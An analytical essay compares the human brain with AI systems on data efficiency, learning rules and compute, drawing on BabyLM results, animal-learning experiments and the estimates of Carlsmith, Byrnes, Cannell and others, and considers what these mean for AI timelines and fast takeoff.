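Many estimates put the whole brain's compute at about the level of the machines that drive or handle objects, and a person uses only part of the brain for either task. Moravec thought 1e9 operations a second would be enough for a robot to navigate, find objects and control its arms. The card that ran π0 provides about 100,000 times that, but π0 was far less capable than a person. This fits Moravec's view that the brain is hard to match at movement, although better training data might let a much smaller model do the same work.

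## Has evolution found learning algorithms that machines lack?

Robots handle objects badly partly because they need so much practice. People and animals are often more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn a skill from far fewer examples. The gap is easiest to measure in language, because researchers can count the words a child hears and the words in a model's training data.

### Words heard and words read

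Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, estimate that young children hear 10 million to 100 million words, while many current language models are trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

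Some models are trained on even more text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on over 32 trillion tokens. At two tokens a word, this is 16 trillion words, or 320,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. Epoch AI has found that language models' training sets grow 3.7-fold a year.

The model also learns things that no five-year-old knows, such as tax law and programming. But a person who kept encountering words at the same rate would have encountered only 200 million by age 20, and some 20-year-olds can program.

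Children also learn from what they see. A child awake 12 hours a day takes in about 1.6e15 bits through the eyes by the age of five, using Koch's estimate of 10 million bits a second for each eye. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of its training text carries at most 17 bits, and the whole text carries at most 5.4e14. By this crude measure, the child gets about three times as much data as the model. However, children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so vision can't explain most of the gap in language.

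### Models with a child's worth of text

Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, one limiting the training text to 100 million words and the other to 10 million.

The best-known test of grammar in the competition, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%, and individual people score close to 90%. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

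More recent scores are no better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the top English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, from a model in the 100-million-word class. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading models from the 10-million-word track in September.

| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 67–73% | 50% |
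| Keeping track of objects that move between boxes | 17–29% | about 20% |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 36–41% | 37.5% |

A rule change may explain part of the drop in grammar scores. Since 2025 the organisers have limited each model to about ten training passes over its text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, note that models had done better the year before when they were trained with more passes.

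Small models do worst on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Models trained on up to 50 million words did barely better than chance on questions of this kind, and more text didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether a learner without built-in knowledge of language can learn grammar from what a child hears.

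But grammar scores alone exaggerate how much models can learn from scarce data. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had read trillions of tokens. The small models fell clearly behind on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

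On the evidence so far, children's advantage probably lies more in how they learn than in the kind of language they hear. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Feng and Frank trained small models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each model was better at predicting speech from its own home, but 95% of that advantage came from words absent from its training data, and grammar scores hardly differed between homes.

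### Learning with a million neurons

Efficient learning doesn't require a large brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and it can learn in a few visits which colour marks a source of sugar. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly past a colour at the entrance to a maze and then choose the branch marked with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, without further training, the bees still chose the matching pattern more often than chance.

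In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a ball into a marked circle for a reward. Bees that had watched a trained bee do this three times succeeded on 99% of their own attempts, compared with 34% for bees that had seen no demonstration. The trained bee always moved the farthest of three balls, but the observers usually chose the nearest, so they had learned more than a sequence of movements.

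Experiments show that bees can learn new tasks quickly with a tiny brain. They don't show how much of that speed comes from the bee's learning rule, because a bee also inherits an interest in colours, scents and sugar, and circuits for flying and finding its way.

Animals also keep learning throughout life, unlike most AI systems. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads medical scans. The program performs worse at a hospital with different scanners and can't correct itself, whereas a doctor who moved there would adapt.

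### What evolution may have supplied

One proposal is that animals inherit expectations about which events go together. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweet water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats made ill later avoided the taste but not the light and noise, while those given shocks avoided the light and noise but not the taste. Evolution had made some associations easier to learn than others. Similar inherited structure may also explain how quickly children learn grammar, but this is a conjecture.

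In a 2016 paper, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain learns using many goals, which differ between regions and change with age, so that an infant learns the right things in a useful order. By contrast, a language model usually trains on one simple goal, predicting the next token. Goals suit a small genome because they can take little information to specify and still greatly reduce the experience needed to learn.

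In a similar theory, Steven Byrnes argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns its contents from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies rewards and teaching signals. For example, an innate circuit might recognise a face only crudely, but that would be enough to trigger attention and learning in the cortex at the right time.

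Chicks provide good evidence for this division of labour. A newly hatched chick prefers shapes that resemble a hen's head and neck, then learns to recognise the particular hen it follows. In experiments in the 1980s, damage to one part of the forebrain impaired this learning but left the innate preference intact.

The brain also has a signal that looks like the one in some learning programs. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkey neurons that release dopamine. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. This closely matches the prediction error

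δ = r + γV′ − V,

where r is the reward just received, V the total future reward the animal expected a moment ago, V′ what it expects now, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

Rewards that evolution has tuned can help a learner. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated an agent that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They scored it solely on how much of the time it wasn't hungry, and searched for the reward that produced the best score. The best reward also penalised thirst. But the simulated world was very small, and nobody has written down the human brain's rewards or shown that they explain its sample efficiency, so that part of Marblestone's and Byrnes's theories remains conjecture.

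Animals can also choose their experience. Suppose a learner wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it chooses each temperature to test, it can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests, whereas it would need on the order of 1,000 if the temperatures came at random.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket that moved as the first one did. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walkers learned to guide their paws by sight. Infants also seem to run experiments. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found that 11-month-olds who had seen a ball apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it on a table, while those who had seen an object apparently float tended to drop it.

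This evidence is strong for learning about movement and objects but weaker for learning language. Since 2025, BabyLM has included a track in which small models learn by interacting with a larger one. Charpentier and colleagues report that this was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text.

### Backpropagation and the brain

Another proposal is that neurons have a better rule for changing their connections than AI models do. Nearly all large AI models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights together.

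Suppose a network has two weights in a row. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the first weight would raise the output by three times that increase, because the second weight multiplies it by 3. A small increase in the second weight would raise the output by twice that increase. Backpropagation therefore assigns the first weight an error of 1 × 3 = 3 and the second an error of 1 × 2 = 2. Subtracting a hundredth of each error from its weight gives weights of 1.97 and 2.98 and an output of 5.87, which is closer to 5.

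In a deep network, the error passes backwards through every layer. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, however many weights there are. Testing each weight separately would take one forward pass per weight, or 1e14 passes for a network with as many connections as the brain.

Neurons seem unable to do this exactly, for several reasons:

- The error for the first weight depends on the value of the second. Synapses carry signals one way, and a neuron has no known way to read the strength of synapses further along.
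- The network has to remember its activity from the forward pass until the error comes back. New signals reach the brain all the time.
- Errors are precise numbers that can be positive or negative, while a spike is all or nothing.

Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, argue that brains must instead combine local rules such as Hebbian learning with chemicals like dopamine, which signal to many synapses at once whether things went well. That signal alone doesn't indicate whether a particular synapse helped, so the brain would have to find out by trial and error.

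The brain might still approximate backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors backwards through fixed random connections, and small networks still learned because their forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. In 2023 Valerio Francioni and colleagues reported that neurons in the mouse cortex can receive individual teaching signals. Their mice earned rewards by making some chosen neurons more active and others less active. Depending on the outcome, signals in the dendrites of the two groups changed in opposite directions, which a single broadcast of dopamine couldn't cause.

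Neurons also have learning rules that standard AI training lacks. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues found that one strong electrical event in a neuron of the mouse hippocampus can make that neuron respond to a particular place from then on. The event strengthens synapses that are active up to several seconds before or after it, so the neuron learns from a single experience.

Such rules have been hard to scale up. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several brain-like methods came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits but fell far behind it on a large set of photographs. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers with predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and adjusts its weights using only local errors. These networks were much deeper than earlier ones trained this way, but the tasks were simple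 image classification. No brain-like rule has yet beaten backpropagation at training a large language model, so if the brain's own rule is better, we don't know how to copy it.

### Hinton's case for the machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, long assumed that the brain had a better learning algorithm. In 2023 he said he now thought backpropagation might be better. His reason was that GPT-4 stored hundreds of times more facts than any one person knows, even though large language models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion.

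A rough calculation supports him on how densely models store knowledge. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which would be 2.4e12 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1. If a person stores at most 1e12 bits in 1e14 synapses, as Byrnes estimates, each synapse holds at most 0.01 bits on average, 1/360 as much as a weight. But by Cannell's estimate of 5 bits per synapse, a synapse holds slightly more than a weight.

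Hinton recognises that the two learners face different problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion weights that was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 40 tokens per weight. A five-year-old has about 2 million synapses for every word heard. The model has to fit a lot of text into few connections, whereas the child has many connections and little experience. GPT-4 also held more knowledge than any person, partly because it was trained on more text. When a model gets only as much text as a child, as in BabyLM, the child does better.

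Hinton's other argument is that digital copies can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each read different text, then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns from all of it. For DeepSeek-V3.1, one full set of changes at 16 bits per weight is 1.1e13 bits. A person talking at 40 bits a second would need 8,500 years to pass on that much. The comparison overstates the machines' advantage because most of those bits add little new information, but developers already train models this way, which brains can't do.

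He also pointed out that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, much as a person does, but a model needs a lot of data to acquire that ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the circuits behind it appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the number of words a child hears by age five.

### Did evolution do the pre-training?

Many people object that comparing a child with an untrained model is unfair, because the child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, the stage in which a model reads trillions of words.

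However, the human genome is far too small for that to be a good analogy, since DeepSeek-V3.1's weights contain about 900 times as much data.

The limit is even tighter for language. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. If half of those changes happened in the human lineage and a tenth of them matter, fewer than 2 million letters separate us from an ancestor that couldn't talk. Older genes also contribute to language, but they can't contain a grammar or a vocabulary.

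A learning method, on the other hand, can be very short. The code for training a language model can fit in a few thousand lines. The genome has plenty of room for an architecture, a set of rewards and some rules for changing synapses. The limit on the genome's size therefore suggests that evolution supplied a good way of learning and some simple expectations, but little detailed knowledge.

The objection is correct that finding this method took an enormous search. But engineers search too, and nobody counts their failed experiments as part of a model's training data. Yang and colleagues describe an AI system that did its own research on BabyLM, testing one training method after another, and produced the model with the highest overall score in the September comparison.

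### Needing less data or less compute

A learner that needs less data may need more compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. Making the networks bigger and training them repeatedly on the same text eventually worsened their performance, because they began to memorise it. The researchers fixed this by penalising large weights about 30 times as heavily as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this approach would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to perform as well.

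Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. They saved many versions of a network as it trained, made each learn partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. The result matched a baseline that had 12.9 times as much data, but it took 960 passes through the text. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per weight for each token, so for a network of 1.8 billion weights this comes to

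6 × 1.8e9 × 1e8 × 960 ≈ 1e21 FLOPs.

If the baseline network was the same size and read its larger text once, saving 12.9 times the data took 74 times the compute.

A child's brain may also make up for limited data with more computation. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1.6e23 operations in five years, about 150 times as many as Mandal and colleagues used. Even at the low end of his range, it would perform more than they used. Most of those operations serve seeing and moving, but the comparison shows that hearing few words doesn't imply that a child's brain does little computation.

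The difference between data and compute is even clearer for large models. K2-Horizon uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 2e24 FLOPs. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 6e23 in 20 years. The model was trained on nearly 40,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered, but with about 3 times as many operations. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's compute, the model used anywhere from 330 times as many operations as the person to one-thirtieth as many.

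On some narrow tasks, machines can already learn from as little data as people do. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues trained a program called EfficientZero on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On more than half of the games, it beat human testers who had practised for a similar time. It did so by learning a model of each game and using it to plan ahead, which takes extra computing for every move. The comparison favoured the testers, because they already knew what a ladder or a bullet was and EfficientZero didn't. But the games had simple pictures and a few buttons, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can learn language or the handling of ordinary objects from similarly little data.

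## Could a machine free of these constraints match the brain with far less compute?

A program that learns Atari games in two hours is evidence about one narrow kind of task. A more general argument starts from the brain's constraints:

1. Much of the brain's design is an answer to constraints such as noise, slow signals and scarce energy.
2. Engineers don't share these constraints, or share them only in a milder form.
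3. So a machine could do the same tasks with far fewer operations.

Both premises are true, but they show only that the best possible machine needs no more operations than the best possible brain. To conclude that it needs far fewer, we also have to assume that brains use most of their operations to cope with constraints. Brains often use other resources instead. Myelin, for example, takes up space to make signals arrive sooner, so a machine that didn't need it could be smaller but would still perform just as many operations.

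The argument also leaves out constraints that machines have and brains don't, above all the time that most chips spend fetching data from memory.

### What each constraint costs in operations

| Constraint | How the brain copes | What engineers can do | Effect on the number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy parts | Uses several neurons and synapses for one variable | Use reliable parts | Falls |
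| Slow signals | Does nearly everything in parallel, in few steps | Use methods with many steps in sequence | May fall, depending on the task |
| Scarce energy | Fires rarely, through weak synapses | Buy more energy | Doesn't fall, but a machine can afford more |
| Growth and upkeep | Builds and repairs itself while running | Use factories and technicians | None (saves energy) |
| Volume of wiring | Keeps most connections short | Link distant parts, at some cost in moving data | Uncertain |
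| Small genome | Repeats a few circuits and learns the rest | Copy trained networks and tailor each part | Uncertain |
| No redesign | Modifies old parts | Start again | Uncertain |

Noise offers the clearest saving, because one reliable unit can replace a pool of noisy neurons and the messages they exchange.

A chip's speed could also reduce the number of operations it needs. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes cites theories in which the cortex represents each item by a random set of active neurons from a giant pool. A chip could instead give each item a serial number and look it up. But a plain serial number wouldn't record how much two sets overlap, so the saving depends on whether the brain uses that overlap.

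The energy constraint is different because scarce energy already pushed the brain towards using few operations, so removing the constraint doesn't make any of them unnecessary. An engineer with a power station can run a method that takes a thousand times as many operations as the brain's. That may make a machine much easier to build, but the machine would use more compute than the brain.

It is unclear whether removing the brain's limits on wiring would reduce the compute needed. A designer with room for more connections might use more operations, or might reach the same answer in fewer steps. A commenter on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* argues that because synapses learn only from local signals, the brain probably trains many of its connections badly. If so, a machine that trains all its connections together could manage with fewer. A machine free of the genome's limits could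 also use circuits tailored to each job. These might need fewer operations than a few repeated circuits, but someone would have to find them first.

A different design could reduce the compute needed more than any other change, or not reduce it at all. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a network smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person, though the program runs that network many times per move, so the comparison applies to size and not to operations. He thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would be better at science than people are. Byrnes is less hopeful. When people propose a different structure for intelligence, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or does something better. He estimates that dropping irrelevant functions, such as smell, would reduce the compute needed by about a factor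 of 2.

Firm lower limits do little to settle this question. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually ran a human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after centuries of work. One objection is that a machine has to do at least some processing on its input. Two human eyes send the brain about 2e7 bits a second, so handling each bit once takes up to 2e7 operations a second. That is 50 million times below 1e15 FLOP/s, and nobody knows how far below 1e15 FLOP/s a clever design could go.

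### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how dropping redundancy and adding digital overheads pull against each other. Every input here is an assumption:

- **The brain's compute:** 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure.
- **Redundancy:** reliable parts cut the number of operations by a factor of 3 or 100. The evidence on noise allows anything from 1 to a few hundred for neurons.
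- **Overhead for moving data:** the hardware needs a peak speed 3 or 100 times higher than the useful operations alone would require.

The higher overhead is based on the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. It can perform 8.3e13 FLOPs a second but fetch only 1e12 bytes a second from its memory. If it fetches a one-byte weight for each operation, it performs about 1e12 operations a second, just over 1% of its peak. The lower overhead applies if many copies of a network share each fetched weight, which lets the chips reach a third of their peak.

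| | Redundancy factor 3 | Redundancy factor 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 3e14 | 1e13 |
| Hardware needed with overhead of 3 | 1e15 FLOP/s | 3e13 FLOP/s |
| Hardware needed with overhead of 100 | 3e16 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s |

The number of useful operations falls in both columns, but the compute the hardware must supply ranges from 33 times less than the brain's assumed compute to 33 times more. A 100-fold reduction from removing redundancy can be entirely offset by the time a chip sits idle while data arrives from memory.

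Even 3e16 FLOP/s would take only about two of NVIDIA's Rubin chips running at their 8-bit peak. Memory is a tighter limit, since a network with one byte for each of 1e14 synapses would fill about 350 of them. If dropping redundancy removes connections in the same proportion, that falls to about 120 chips or 4, depending on how much redundancy is dropped. A computer engineer who replied to Byrnes estimated in a similar way that it would take 960 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. The engineer guessed the whole system would cost perhaps $50 million, which large AI companies could easily afford.

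Carlsmith leaves such overheads out of his estimates by assuming enough memory and fast enough connections. He finds arguments for figures both above and below his range, and thinks the arguments for lower figures are stronger. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

His report gives a good example of how memory and operations can substitute for each other. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step.

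### One graphics card

Byrnes expects far less hardware to be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed, after people have had a few years to make it efficient. The AGI he has in mind could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

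He starts from Carlsmith's method but takes the low end of each range. He assumes that 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arrive at synapses each second and counts one FLOP for each, which gives an upper limit of 1e14 FLOP/s. He counts so few partly because, in one model of cortical neurons, about ten neighbouring synapses have to be active together to have an effect, and any one such group is enough. Checking for such a group takes simple logic and no multiplication.

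Byrnes removes another factor of about 100, because a machine could use the brain's methods directly without simulating neurons. He admits that he is "stating this without justification", but he offers analogies. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced it perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, although less exact ones had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

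The console shows how much extra processing power exactness can require, since the perfect version needed a processor 120 times as fast as the rough one. But even the rough version needed a processor eight times as fast as the console's own. Moving a method to different hardware can add operations as well as remove them.

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thinks Byrnes's figure is about a thousand times too low. Chemical processes inside a neuron may be too slow to affect its immediate response but still matter for learning. He estimates that each small compartment of a neuron behaves like a system of ten interacting variables that changes 100 times a second. This comes to about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 1e17 for the whole brain. He says his estimate would be much lower for a machine that didn't have to learn.

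Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system from scratch as well as run it, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5e24 FLOPs. An RTX 4090 can do a thousandth of that in a year at full speed.

Matching the brain with far less compute depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes's evidence that it exists is the human cortex, which learns everything from language to rocket design with one fairly uniform structure. That suggests a general learner can be compact, but not that it could run on far less compute than the brain. For that claim, Byrnes relies on the much weaker argument about simulation.

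He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. They don't refute his hardware estimate, because even if one system needs a data centre, a better method might not.

### A thousand cards for a thousand minds

Cannell accepts about 1e14 synaptic events a second but denies that a graphics card can handle them one FLOP at a time. Brains are sparse, in both their connections and their activity. Graphics chips reach their peak speed only on dense grids of numbers. Cannell reckons that a dense grid for the cortex would need ten times as many entries as there are synapses, mostly zeros, and that the chip would have to go through it 100 times a second:

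1e14 × 10 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

The brain's energy-saving features therefore make it awkward to copy on hardware that doesn't need to save energy. Cannell expects early human-level AI to need roughly the same resources as a brain. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that if we fully understood the brain, we could train his group of 1,000 minds on 1,000 chips in about a month for $1 million. He expects later chips to combine memory with processing, as synapses do.

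Byrnes replied that if the brain's huge, sparse network saved operations, the brain should do more thinking per operation than a language model does. He compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the tenth of the cortex that he thinks does similar work. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, that tenth performs 3e12 operations in 0.3 seconds, his guess at the length of a thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3e11 operations for one step of running and learning, which made it ten times as efficient.

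That is probably too low for GPT-3. At the usual 6 FLOPs per weight, its 175 billion weights need about 1e12 FLOPs, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of 3. This assumes a length for a thought and treats one step of GPT-3 as worth one thought. Both assumptions are guesses, and either could be wrong by more than a factor of 3. The comparison doesn't support Cannell's claim that sparse networks save operations, but it is too rough to refute it.

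### Does superintelligence need more power than a country?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They estimate the power that a machine more intelligent than people would use as

power = power of one brain × f × G × s,

where f is how many times more energy computers need than brains for the same computation, G is the number of brains the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They take 12 watts for a brain, 2.7e13 for f and 3 for s, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. To surpass one person, the machine would need 9.7e14 watts. To surpass all 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8e24. The United States can generate about 1.2e12.

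Stiefel and Coggan's totals depend almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse cortex. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than 8 hours for each second of brain activity. Scaling this up to 1e11 neurons gives 2.7 gigawatts, before correcting for the slow speed. That is 225 million times a brain's 12 watts, but Stiefel and Coggan give the ratio as 900 million, so their totals are about four times too high.

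A larger problem is that they assume a task requires a fixed amount of computation. The same multiplication can take one operation or millions, as the simulated pocket calculator shows. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but insist that it must do as much computation, just as an ox and a car must do the same work to pull a cart. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. With that saving and the corrected ratio, a machine that surpassed one person would need about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity, so it would be possible even on their own assumptions.

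The AI systems of 2026 are hard to reconcile with their premise. The Blue Brain figures imply that running one human brain in real time would take about 4e23 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that even 1e21 FLOP/s, 400 times less, would be too low to match the brain. Binder estimates that OpenAI's search for its Navier–Stokes proof used 6.5e23 FLOPs in total, enough to run one brain for about 1.6 seconds at the Blue Brain rate.

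Stiefel and Coggan caution that success in limited domains doesn't prove human-level intelligence, and a proof in fluid mechanics is a limited domain. But the proof does show that a machine can use far less computation than they say is required and still do work that defeated generations of mathematicians. Their fixed ratio also leaves out progress in methods. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, reports a study by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues which found that AI models on local computers did 5.3 times as much useful work per watt as they had two years earlier. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7.

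Power supplies are growing too. Import AI (2025) describes plans by two little-known companies, Luma and Poolside, for sites of 2 gigawatts each. One such site would have about 1/500,000 of the power needed to surpass one person, by Stiefel and Coggan's lower figure. Filled with Rubin chips, it would have a peak of 1.4e22 FLOP/s, which equals the compute of 14 million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate.

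The cost of electricity need not prevent people from running a computer that uses far more power than a brain, either. Byrnes estimates that electricity for a computer drawing 1,000 times a brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would cost about $2 an hour. Energy would limit how many of these computers could run, since all the generating capacity in the United States could supply only 60 million of them.

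### Is an intricate brain evidence that AI is hard to build?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the brain's intricacy and efficiency are only weak evidence that it is very hard to match, because evolution tends to make things intricate and efficient whether or not a simpler design would also work. A bird's wing has feathers, hollow bones and fine muscular control, but the first aeroplanes flew with fixed wings of wood and cloth.

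Suppose evolution would produce an intricate brain with 99% probability if no simple design for intelligence existed, and with 95% probability if one did. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely, and then learned that the brain is intricate, should raise the chance that no simple design exists from 50% to only 51%. The numbers are invented, but as long as the first two are close together, the brain's intricacy is weak evidence against a simple design. Decades of failed attempts to build something are better evidence that it is hard to build.

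Kokotajlo's argument is about whether a working machine is hard to build, not how efficient it would be. The first aeroplanes were much less efficient than birds. The argument would still hold if an early machine that matched people likewise used far more compute than a brain, as it might.

### Timelines and what comes after human level

If Byrnes is right, hardware has been good enough for years, and the date of human-level AI depends on when someone finds the algorithm. In 2025 he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away. Chip counts would then be a poor way to forecast its arrival. Monitoring large data centres would also do little to control it, since he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. The new approach may not take long to find, however. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points out that human-level AI would probably still use neural networks,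 and that some of the main steps towards today's models came only a few years apart.

Carlsmith's estimate also suggests that software is the main obstacle. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1e24 operations in its first 30 years. Ajeya Cotra doubted that so little compute would be enough to train an AI that transformed the world. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* quotes her argument that, if it were enough, there would be a good chance that developers could already have trained such an AI with less compute than the largest run of 2019, which used about 1e23 FLOPs. Developers have since used more than 1e24 FLOPs in training, and their models surpass people at some tasks but not all. With present methods, then, as many operations as a brain performs in 30 years aren't enough for a model to learn everything a person does.

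If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every 6 to 8 months, even a hundredfold saving from dropping redundancy would shift a forecast by only about four years. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that put the halving time in this range, though he thinks they are somewhat misleading and wouldn't apply to the brain-like systems he expects.

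Cannell's view matters mainly for what happens after machines reach human level. He thinks brains are already near the practical limits of efficiency, so matching them would use up most of the available improvement in hardware. He therefore rejects what *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* calls "foom", in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours. If brains were instead a million times less efficient than those limits allow, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines reached human level, or make the same gains much faster if AI did the engineering.

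One reply in the discussion of that essay is that chimpanzee brains are presumably about as efficient as ours, yet people can do vastly more. An efficient brain can still be small or lack language. Byrnes likewise expects machines to gain from more neurons, higher speed and copies that pool what they learn, none of which requires more efficient parts. He thinks researchers could turn a system that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence in at most two years, with perhaps 30 person-years of work.

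Another commenter expects better software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement, most likely about 100-fold within 6 to 12 months, before slow changes in hardware limit further gains. That is slower than foom but far faster than the pace of new chips. Cannell's limits on energy per operation do little to rule out such an improvement.
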